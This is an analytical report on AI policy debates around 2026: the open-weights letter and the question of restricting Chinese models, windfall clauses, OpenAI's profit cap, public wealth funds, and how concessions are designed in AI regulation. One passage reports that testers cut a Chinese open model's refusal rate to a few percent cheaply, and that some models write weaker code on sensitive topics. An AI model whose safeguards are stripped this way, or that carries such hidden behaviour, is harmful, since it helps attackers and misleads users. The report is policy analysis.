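None of the first 25 companies to sign the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that the list grew to 133 signatories by 28 July, including OpenAI, and to more than 270 by 3 August. The later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Google,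 Amazon and Mistral, but not Anthropic.

The table compares several companies' likely interests with what they did.

| Company | Ban on Chinese models | Ban on all powerful open models | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Loses | Loses | Yes, among the first 25 |
| Meta | Probably gains | Loses | Yes, among the first 25 |
| Mistral | Probably gains | Loses | Yes |
| DoorDash | Loses | Loses | Yes |
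| Airbnb | Loses | Loses | No |
| OpenAI and Google | Probably gain | Probably gain overall | Yes, but later |
| Anthropic | Probably gains | Gains | No |

Commercial interest explains the first 25 well. Meta might have welcomed a ban on only its Chinese rivals' models, but such a ban could set a precedent for restricting Meta's own. Amjad Masad, the chief executive of the coding company Replit, made this argument openly.

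It explains the later signatures less well. OpenAI and Google earn far more from closed models than from the open ones they also publish, so they would probably gain from either ban. But signing required little of them, and the text didn't commit them to defending Chinese models. By then, not signing might also have looked like asking for protection from cheaper rivals.

Either self-interest or sincere fear could explain why Anthropic didn't sign, since it sells closed models, was the alleged victim of the distillation, and has long warned about dangerous capabilities. Airbnb also had a stake but didn't sign, perhaps because House investigators had been asking about its use of Chinese models since April. DoorDash did sign, although the investigators turned to it in July.

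Some signatories had interests besides sales. EleutherAI is a research group that studies open models, and Goodfire develops tools for looking inside them. Both would lose access to the models they study if open weights were banned.

### The case for restriction

Even the companies concede in their letter that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. If a closed model proves dangerous, its developer can withdraw it in minutes, as Anthropic showed in June. Private negotiation with Moonshot over Kimi K3 may have been possible until 27 July, but no agreement after that could have removed the copies.

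On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report making the case in detail. Its most serious evidence concerns hacking. American testers found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had refused to release generally five months earlier. The model normally refused about 95% of harmful requests, but Bot Mutiny reports that testers cut the refusal rate to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The chairmen also describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

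The chairmen also fear dependence. They compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through rural American phone networks because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. A model can be harder to detect than network equipment. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out. Researchers have also found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions politically sensitive topics.

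These dangers need different rules. Keeping Chinese models out of American power stations would reduce dependence and the harm from hidden flaws, but it would do little against hackers, who can download the weights in another country or ignore the law at home. A capability ban could stop new dangerous releases, but if only the United States adopted one, Chinese developers such as Zhipu could still publish models that Meta could not. Stopping the release of models that help hackers would therefore take China's cooperation.

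Rules for hosts could still help a little. The startups noted that most people use the largest models through specialised cloud companies, because few can afford the hardware. A host that checks its customers could stop casual criminals, but not well-funded ones, who can rent or buy their own chips.

A ban might also speed up the development of frontier closed models. Sina quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI as calling open models a natural brake on AI, because cheap competition leaves the leading labs with less money to train the next model. If he is right, users who switched to closed models under a ban would help pay for more powerful ones.

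### What Washington did and why

By early December 2026, the US government had not banned ordinary commercial use of Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that as of mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation either. Zhou describes a narrower response: limits on government purchases, defences against distillation, and support for American open models.

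Congress mostly moved in the same direction. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, the House chairmen called for keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and for labels showing which models a product contains. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they aimed partly to ensure that American companies don't have to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

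Adding a lab to the Entity List might have changed less than opponents feared. The list mainly restricts what American suppliers can sell to a company, though American Action Forum describes it as requiring Americans to get a licence to use a lab's technology. Zhipu is already on the list, but its model GLM-5.2 was still adopted faster than any other that the hosting company Vercel tracked in 2026, according to Huxiu. A listing might deter cautious companies but not others.

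The July letters came too late to explain why the government originally held back from a ban. An official panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List in 2025. The administration held off to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which appeared five weeks before the first letter.

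Fear of Beijing's reaction can't be the whole explanation, though, because in November the administration restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the pressure on Chinese developers from that rule and from American labs' efforts to stop distillation. The administration was willing to hurt Moonshot by restricting its access to chips, but it had not been willing to stop American companies from using Moonshot's models.

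Enforcement explains part of that difference. Officials can't find every copy of a file that anyone can rename and pass on, but they could order the large American hosts to stop offering Chinese models, and companies like Airbnb would probably obey a ban. The difficulty of policing downloads is a good reason not to ban private use, but a weaker one not to ban commercial use.

The letters probably mattered most here. They showed officials that a commercial ban would hurt hundreds of American companies, from Nvidia to startups with a few employees, whereas most of those directly hurt by the chip rule were abroad. The limits Washington pursued also fall largely in areas where the startups had already accepted stricter rules, although the House chairmen want outright bars on some uses. This could be the result of successful lobbying, or the government may have started with its own purchases because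 those are the easiest to control. No official is on record as crediting the letters.

In a letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published in August, some senators wrote that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting American models gave buyers more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models.

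## Windfall clauses: what investors and staff would give up

A windfall clause is a binding contract in which an AI developer agrees to give away part of any enormous profits it earns. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that firms sign early, while such profits still seemed unlikely and nobody knew who would earn them. The clause would take money from a developer's owners, but very little unless the developer became more profitable than any company in history. It would not stop anyone from building, releasing or buying AI.

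### The brackets

The payment works like an income tax, in which each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The bracket thresholds are shares of world output, so they rise as the world economy grows. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration. The dollar figures assume that world output is now about $120 trillion a year.

| Annual profit before tax, as a share of world output | In dollars today | Share given away |
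|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

At three levels of profit, a firm would owe:

| Annual profit | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.6% |
| $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10.5% |
| $18 trillion | $5.2 trillion | 28.7% |

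When the report came out, Saudi Aramco was the only company with enough profit to owe anything. Nvidia would probably owe something now, since its gross profit is about $350 billion a year. After other costs, its profit may be close to the first row. The third row is hard to imagine, because O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that a firm with a 20% profit margin would reach the top bracket only if its sales equalled half the world's output.

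The low 1% rate is partly meant to give firms and recipients practice. A firm that has made small payments for years would find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound by the contract, and recipients would have time to learn how to spend the money.

Those recipients are the least settled part of the proposal. An independent body would distribute the money, by default to the whole world, but the report leaves open whether it should go to people or countries, and whether poorer ones should get more. The money could pay for health programmes, which, according to the report, may do more good per dollar than cash. An equal split of the $251 billion among everyone alive would give each person about $30.

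### Why the promise looks cheap now

A shareholder deciding whether to support the clause should multiply the payment by the chance of ever owing it, then discount it to today's money. If a firm has a probability p of owing W every year forever, starting in T years, and the discount rate is r, then

expected cost today = p × W / (r × (1 + r)^(T − 1))

The table uses the $251 billion payment and a 10% discount rate. The last column is for someone who owns $10,000 of shares in a company now worth $1 trillion.

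| Chance of the windfall | Years until first payment | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to the shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | $4.1 billion | $41 |
| 10% | 10 | $106 billion | $1,064 |
| 50% | 3 | $1.04 trillion | $10,364 |

By the last row, the clause costs the shareholder more than her shares were originally worth. She would still be much richer than before, because her share of the windfall profits would be worth about $99,000. The clause takes 10.5% of the windfall in every row, and its cost is small in the first rows only because the windfall is worth little there.

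O'Keefe and colleagues do a similar calculation for a firm with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060, and get $649 million. They discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year. Dividing by 1.1, as is standard for a 10% rate, gives about $1.08 billion. They compare their figure with the $414 million that the most generous American corporate donor gave in 2015 (in 2010 dollars). But that was one year's giving, and the cost of the clause covers all future years, so the clause is a smaller burden than the comparison suggests.

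#### Whether directors may sign

The legal argument for the clause also rests on its low expected cost. Delaware corporate law, which governs most large American companies, lets directors give money away if the gift is reasonable and they believe it benefits the company. Delaware courts use the limit on tax-deductible donations, 10% of taxable income, as a rough guide to what is reasonable. A payment under the clause could exceed that limit, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the decision by what directors could expect when they signed.

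Proponents compare windfall clauses to stock options. In 2005, when investors valued Facebook at about $100 million, the company granted Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion. The grant looks absurd in hindsight but was probably reasonable at the time. But no Delaware court has ruled on a windfall clause, and the argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. Directors of a $1 trillion company could easily defend a promise with an expected cost of $4 billion. They would struggle to defend one with an expected cost of $106 billion, unless they could point to a large benefit in return or a duty to the public like the one Anthropic's directors have.

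### Who would bear it

Existing shareholders would bear most of the cost, even if the company later sold shares to new investors. Suppose a company would be worth $1 trillion after raising $100 billion, and signing the clause reduces that to $900 billion. New investors would then ask for 11.1% of the company for their $100 billion, instead of 10%. The existing shareholders' stake would be worth $800 billion instead of $900 billion, so they would bear the whole loss.

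**Later investors** would lose only if they misjudged the chance of a windfall, or if the company signed the clause after they had bought shares. If the company were listed, many of the losers would be people with pensions, as they would be under a pause.

Employees who already hold shares would lose money just as other shareholders would. An engineer with $3 million of shares in the $1 trillion company would give up about $12,000 in the first row of the table and $319,000 in the second. New staff could ask for more shares to make up the difference, or they might accept less pay because some people like working for a company that has made such a promise. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages. If AI researchers behaved the same way, staff would bear part of the cost and shareholders would bear less.

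Governments could lose tax revenue. If the payment counted as a charitable donation, the firm that earned $2.4 trillion could deduct up to $240 billion from its taxable income. At America's 21% corporate tax rate, the firm would save up to $50 billion, so the Treasury would in effect pay a fifth of the contribution to a fund that might spend most of the money abroad.

Customers should pay little, because a charge on profit, like a fixed licence fee, doesn't change the price that earns a firm the most.

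### Objections to the clause

The first worry is that a firm which keeps less of its profit will invest less. If the payment were not tax-deductible, a project in the top bracket that earned 20% a year before tax would earn only 5% after a 25% tax and the 50% payment, a return few investors would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that windfall profits are too unlikely to affect decisions today, and that in a world with such profits, sharing them would matter more than increasing them. The first answer no longer holds once a firm reaches the higher brackets, which is when the payments begin to matter.

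The effect on research should be milder. Accounting rules make companies subtract most research spending from profit at once, so a firm in the 20% bracket that spent another $1 billion on research would owe $200 million less that year. The clause would therefore cover a fifth of the cost of the research as well as taking a fifth of any profit it produced. Companies subtract the cost of data centres over several years, so the reduction in what they owe would come more slowly.

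Investors could also move their money to a rival that hasn't signed a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could pay in shares and give new investors a prior claim on windfall profits. That would protect new investors but create a loophole. If the company kept issuing exempt shares until they made up 99% of the total, the clause would cover only 1% of its profits.

Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, objects that the money might pass from millions of shareholders to the control of one chief executive. The executive couldn't spend it on personal luxuries but could spend it on political causes, with only a weak board to object. Executives would then have even more to gain from winning the race to build advanced AI, and more to lose if a rival with opposite politics won. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed giving the money to an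 outside body instead, but Larks replies in the comments that managers would have great influence over how that body was set up. Larks suggests that all firms name the same recipients in advance. This seems right, and if the money went to everyone in equal cash payments, an executive would have little control over it.

Larks also notes that the clause applies to profit before tax. If a government taxed windfall profits at 60% and payments under the clause were not deductible, a firm in the clause's top bracket would owe $1.10 on each extra dollar it earned. Defining profit as income after tax would fix this, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting a well-designed global tax replace the clause.

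#### Weak legal remedies

The hardest problem is that breaking the promise could be cheaper than keeping it. Under English law, a court usually awards damages for what the other side lost, and discounts a loss that might never have happened. Suppose a developer breaks the contract just before its breakthrough, when the future payments are really worth $1 trillion. A sceptical judge who thinks the windfall had a 1% chance of happening might award $10 billion, and one who considers it pure speculation might award nothing. The developer could also sell its technology to a firm that never signed. The sale price would count as profit, but an honest buyer would owe nothing on its later earnings.

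O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would treat the promise as binding, but they admit that a company this rich might find loopholes or corrupt the officials meant to enforce it. They suggest giving the recipients shares in the company and making it pay the recipients' legal fees. Owning shares from the start looks like the stronger protection, because the recipients would not have to prove in court that a windfall was coming, but it would also make the promise cost more today.

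### When would firms want to sign?

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack argue that firms might gain from signing, because sharing the prize makes the race safer. In their model, each firm has a given capability and chooses a level of safety. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The firm with the highest score wins, and its safety level determines the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

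The model's main variable is how much a firm minds losing. It runs from 0, where a rival's victory is as good as the firm's own, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as the disaster. The more firms mind losing, the more corners they cut. If the winner has promised its profits to causes that all the firms value to some extent, firms mind losing less and cut fewer corners.

In the model, a race of middling difficulty between two firms that rate losing at 0.5 has a 23% chance of ending in disaster. If both firms pledge the whole windfall, the chance falls to zero, and they come out ahead as long as they rate giving the money away at no more than about 0.4 on the same scale. With five firms, the race is more dangerous and the limit rises to about 0.67, so firms have more reason to sign when the danger is greater. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor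 signs, so that no firm has to go first.

They also find that firms would rarely want to leave the clause after learning where they stand in the race. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already be fully safe without losing its lead. That firm gains nothing from the clause and is the most likely to owe money under it.

The result depends heavily on the size of the pledge. O'Keefe's brackets would take about a tenth of a $2.4 trillion profit. If two firms pledge a tenth and rate giving it away at 0.2, the chance of disaster falls only from 23% to 21% under the same formulas. The model also assumes that firms keep their promises, which the legal problems make doubtful.

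### OpenAI's profit cap

No frontier developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but that doesn't cover the company's other shareholders. OpenAI came closest when it capped what its investors could earn.

In 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, set up a company that could raise money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and later investors had lower caps. The company also capped what employees could earn. Any profit beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

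OpenAI at first raised billions of dollars despite the cap. By 2024 it needed much more, and investors attached conditions. Those who put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Investors and employees received ordinary shares with no cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. It also received the right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years, and it kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

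Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. The table uses an invented total of $1 trillion for the caps and leaves out the extra shares.

| Total value for all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

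The change leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI turns out to be an ordinary success. But it gave investors and staff most of the nonprofit's share of any extreme profits, which are the profits a windfall clause is meant to share.

The investors could withhold $20 billion or more, so their conditions are good evidence that they helped to end the cap. Sam Altman gave another reason in May 2025, writing that the cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. The two explanations are compatible, since investors could put their money into rivals that had no cap. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, won commitments on safety and on the nonprofit's control of the company but allowed the cap to be removed.

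No independent party had a strong reason to defend the cap, either. The nonprofit stood to receive the money, but most of its directors also oversaw the company that needed the investment. The people who might have benefited from the nonprofit's extra trillions didn't know it and weren't represented in the negotiations.

### Taxes and public stakes

Governments could take a share of AI profits without waiting for firms to volunteer. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from their models. At its current sales, Anthropic would owe about $2 billion a year, even in years when it lost money. Unlike a windfall clause, the tax would add to the cost of every sale, so customers would pay part of it through higher prices.

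Public ownership got more attention in 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales give half their stock to a public fund. The fund would use its shareholder votes to block harmful developments and would pay each American about $1,000 a year at first. OpenAI has proposed a milder public wealth fund. In July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

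| Proposal | When the company pays | Loss today on $10,000 of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause (1% chance, 20 years away) | Only after a windfall | $41 |
| Public stake of 5% | At once | $500 |
| Public stake of 50% | At once | $5,000 |

The $1,000 payment looks optimistic. Paying about 340 million people would take $340 billion a year, or 5% of a $6.8 trillion fund. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and large American companies typically pay little more than 1% of their value in dividends each year. At 1%, each person would get $200. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable yet.

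#### Who opposes them

O'Keefe and colleagues predicted in 2020 that a government that took shares in AI firms would face intense opposition and might have to compensate the owners. Critics of the Sanders bill have since warned that it would do unprecedented harm to capital markets and private property, according to *7 טריליון דולר על הכוונת* (קאהאן, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site Ynet. Anthropic was "sitting it out" when OpenAI offered to donate shares, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), although Amodei has supported taxing AI companies to pay for income support.

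But the idea has more powerful supporters than the report expected. President Trump said in June that he would discuss public stakes with AI companies, and told reporters a partnership with the public would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Most Americans favoured taking even half of the companies' stock, according to Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*. The dispute may be more about the size of the stake and the voting rights than about the principle. No such fund is known to exist yet. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out in June that there was no legal mechanism for one, though the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM.

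Some critics think the companies would get too much in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, argues that a fund may protect AI companies from regulation and competition. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the same conflict of interest. Norway's oil fund limits this conflict by investing in thousands of companies worldwide, whereas the Sanders fund would hold only AI shares and could never sell them.

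Sanders wants the public's votes to restrain AI companies, but voters who expected a yearly dividend from those companies would have a new reason to oppose a pause. At the $850 billion valuation that Stan reports, the public fund's half of OpenAI would be worth $425 billion. If a severe pause cut the value of frontier labs by 69%, as McCluskey forecasts, the fund would lose about $293 billion on OpenAI alone.

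## Changing a proposal so that fewer groups lose or object

Legislators often try to save a proposal by making concessions to some of the people who would lose from it. California's legislators exempted startups from SB 1047, but the bill still failed. Most kinds of concession give up some of the safety the proposal was meant to provide, and concessions help politically only if they reach people who can block the proposal.

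| Tool | Whom it relieves | Cost in risk reduction | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption threshold | Small developers | Whatever risk the exempt firms pose | Exempt models get more capable every year |
| Delayed start | Firms with products under way | All the risk during the delay | Opponents win a second delay |
| Exemption for existing activity | Owners of current models and data centres | Current models stay in use | It shuts out newcomers |
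| Tradable allowances | Firms that would find it expensive to cut back | One firm can buy enough for a very large training run | The regulator issues too many |
| Public computing power | Academics, perhaps startups | Little, if the same rules apply | Funding runs out |
| Cash compensation | Whoever receives it | None directly | The payers break their promise |
| Duties conditional on rivals | Firms that fear being overtaken | All of it until the condition is met | One firm holds out |

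### Exemptions, delays and public computing power

Raising a bill's exemption threshold can remove most of its opponents while giving up little safety. In the invented licensing bill, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP exempts nine of the twelve developers, which removes their reason to fight it. If those nine pose a tenth of the danger, the bill keeps nine tenths of its benefit. But the remaining three are probably the richest, so lobbying may shrink much less than the number of opponents.

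A fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models each year as training methods improve. Firms may also split themselves up to stay exempt. The Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer or warm the climate, has rules against this. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025), small manufacturers of cooling equipment can get 32% more money per kilogram than large ones. But the fund counts a company's total use of the chemicals, not just one production line's, and it doesn't treat a company as small if a multinational owns any part of it.

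The added risk from a delay is easier to estimate. If a rule would remove a 0.5% annual chance of a disaster, starting it two years late raises the chance of a disaster by about one percentage point. The increase may be larger, because developers have a reason to finish their largest training runs before the start date. A delay also gives opponents time to win another delay or wait for a friendlier government.

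Exempting existing models and data centres spares the firms that have already spent the most, but if the cut-off date is in the future, they will build as much as they can before it. The Multilateral Fund doesn't pay to convert factory capacity added after 1 January 2020, or 1 January 2024 in countries with later baselines, so nobody can build a plant today in order to be paid to convert it.

Public computing power helps academics without loosening a compute cap for anyone else. At $2 an hour per chip, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would cost about $17.5 million a year. Each year it could run about twelve experiments of 10^24 FLOP each, which is how much computation a typical innovation in training methods might need by 2028. The cluster would be cheap, but academics were never the main opponents of a cap. A legislature could also stop funding the cluster once the cap had passed, and researchers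 who used it to make training more efficient would weaken the cap.

### Tradable allowances

Under a cap-and-trade scheme, a regulator limits the total use of something by issuing a fixed number of allowances, which firms can sell to one another. Bornstein and Bedi propose one for AI, mainly to make AI more efficient, reduce its emissions and give small firms something to sell. It would cover only firms above a threshold of computing use, and only inference (running finished models for customers). Because it would not limit training, it would do little to stop a developer from building a dangerous model.

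In their model, a firm chooses how much computation, x, to use. More computation improves its models, with diminishing returns, but each unit costs a for electricity, cooling and equipment. The firm maximises

u = −x^(−k) − a × x

where k sets how quickly the returns diminish. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Under the scheme, each unit also uses up an allowance that the firm could have sold at a price b, so the firm acts as if computation cost a + b:

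x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the firm uses 10 units without the scheme. If an allowance also costs 0.01, it uses about 7.1 units, or 29% less. An allowance would have to cost three times as much as the computation itself to halve the firm's use.

The firm's choice doesn't depend on how many free allowances it gets, but its profit does. In this example, it is better off than before if it gets free allowances for more than about 8.3 units, because it can sell the ones it doesn't need. If the regulator auctions the allowances, the firm has to pay for all 7.1 units.

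The predicted fall in computing use follows from assuming that allowances have a price. In a real market, the price would depend on how many allowances the regulator issued, and if it issued too many, they would be worthless and nobody would cut back. Bornstein and Bedi would give firms allowances in proportion to the computation they use, so a firm that used more could get more. Their allowances cover electrical power rather than FLOP, so more efficient chips would let firms do more computation under the same cap.

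#### A large and a small developer

Suppose a safety regulator applied the idea to all computing use, including training. A large developer uses 100 units a year and a small one uses 50. The regulator issues 120 allowances, a fifth less than their combined use. Giving up q units costs the large developer 0.1 × q² million dollars in profit and the small one 0.05 × q² million.

If the two developers can't trade allowances, each cuts its use by a fifth. If they can, the small developer cuts 20 units instead of 10 and sells 10 allowances to the large one for $2 million each. At that price, neither would gain from trading more allowances.

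| Arrangement | Units used (large, small) | Large developer | Small developer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 40 free allowances, no trade | 80, 40 | −$40 million | −$5 million | $0 |
| 80 and 40 free allowances, trade | 90, 30 | −$30 million | $0 | $0 |
| 75 and 45 free allowances, trade | 90, 30 | −$40 million | +$10 million | $0 |
| Auction | 90, 30 | −$190 million | −$80 million | +$240 million |

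Trading allowances cuts the developers' combined loss from $45 million to $30 million. An auction leaves computing use the same but transfers $240 million from developers to the government, which could use it to compensate other losers. Developers would fight an auction much harder than free allowances. With free allowances, the regulator could win over the small developer by giving it five more allowances at the large developer's expense.

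Bornstein and Bedi reject auctions because firms might move abroad to avoid paying, which they call "AI leakage". Leakage is a serious problem for a rule that covers only computing within one country, but less so for one that covers everyone who sells there. If the regulator bases free allowances on past use, a startup has to pay $2 million for each allowance that its older rivals got for nothing.

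Trade may also weaken a safety cap. The danger from AI may depend on the largest single training run, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. In the example, trade lets the large developer use 90 units instead of 80. A regulator could solve this by separately limiting the size of any one run.

### Duties that apply only if rivals accept them

Some developers say they would slow down if their rivals did too. A conditional rule would bind nobody until enough competitors had accepted it. If "enough" means all of them, any one firm can block the rule. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect once eleven countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals had joined. An AI rule could start once developers with, say, 80% of the computing power used for frontier models have accepted it.

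Whether rivals would keep to such a deal is the subject of a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves to stay level with safety. Which they do depends on how the risk from racing compares with two limits:

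lower limit = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper limit = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, α is how strongly a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how strongly its profit shrinks as its rival improves. If g is 0.5, α is 20% a year and β is 10% a year, the limits are 5% and 10% a year.

- **Below 5%**, firms that start level with safety won't pace themselves for good, because either would gain by racing.
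- **Between 5% and 10%**, they might race or pace. Both would prefer to pace, but a firm that slows down alone just loses its lead.
- **Above 10%**, pacing can last but constant racing can't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

A conditional rule should help most in the middle range, where each firm wants to slow down only if the other does. The firms can also enforce such a deal themselves if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks it. Faster safety progress lowers both limits of this range, which makes pacing easier. But if profits responded five times as strongly to capability, which may be more realistic for AI, the limits would rise to 25% and 50% a year.

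Pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts. With the same numbers and a 15% discount rate, a 6% annual risk sustains pacing only if progress stays hidden for about two years or less. At a 5.2% risk, the limit is about five months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a lab's internal work could shorten the time that progress stays hidden, which supports the one step that Anthropic has committed to.

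The model leaves out serious obstacles because it has only two firms, which agree on the risk. In reality, a developer that thought the risk was 1% a year would race even if its rival promised not to, and a third firm could overtake both. Even in the model, a leader that is already far ahead of safety may keep racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Real firms would also need a way around antitrust law.

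#### Customers or research

A deal to move computing power into safety work also has to settle who gives it up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that initially gives 50% of its computing power to improving its models, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Taking more from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from research makes them wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when research is finished. If most of those chips could then serve customers, they lose a lot by waiting, so it is better to take the computing power from customers. Otherwise, some should come from research too.

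In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, customers could reduce that chance to 51% by giving up about two months' worth of service. These figures are not forecasts, and they leave out politics. Customers would notice slower service immediately but might never miss a model that arrived a few months late.

### Why firms reject a reform that would help most of them

Compensating the losers should make a proposal easier to pass if the winners gain more than the losers lose, but it often fails because people don't know which group they will be in and don't trust the winners to pay. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows how this uncertainty alone can defeat a reform that most people would gain from.

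Suppose a licensing law affects 100 firms, and 40 of them know they will gain 1 each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of them knows which. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose a third:

(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −1/3

All 60 oppose the law and it fails, although it would have benefited 60 of the 100 firms and produced a total gain of 20. This can happen even if no one is irrational or afraid of risk.

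Uncertainty can also lead people to support a reform that turns out badly for most of them, but then they find out and can repeal it. If they reject a reform that would have helped most of them, they don't find that out and have no reason to change their minds. Fernandez and Rodrik cite trade reforms that authoritarian governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey imposed against the wishes of business. Business later became the reforms' strongest defender.

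A trial period would show firms whether they gain or lose from the law. But if adapting to the law is expensive, firms may reject a temporary version even though they would accept a permanent one. Publishing the exact threshold and the tests before the vote may work better, because more firms could then predict whether they would gain.

In theory, the winners could also compensate the losers. If each of the 60 winners paid two thirds of its gain, the 40 losers would get 1 each and break even, and every winner would keep the remaining third. The 60 uncertain firms could then expect to gain and should support the law. But once it passes, the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying. Firms that foresee this will oppose the law from the start. Fernandez and Rodrik mention this problem only briefly, but it may be the main reason promises of compensation don't persuade people.

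A reform can also gain support after it takes effect. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a published comment on their paper, argues that people move into the activities that a reform rewards and then vote to keep it. A licensing law might create jobs for auditors and safety engineers, who would then defend it, but they can't help pass it before those jobs exist.

### Two groups of losers who got paid

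The Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay compliance by ten years. In 1990, richer countries agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. The fund has helped 144 countries, according to its report *Pioneering environmental change*. UNEP reports that it had received $5.06 billion by May 2025 and approved 10,198 projects. These eliminated 498,605 tonnes of chemicals (weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer), 2% more than expected. The fund had allocated about $9,000 for each weighted tonne, including some spending on other gases and administration. Under its current rules, it covers lost profits and displaced workers as well as new equipment.

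The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The fund was only part of the reason. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and manufacturers found substitutes for most of the chemicals.

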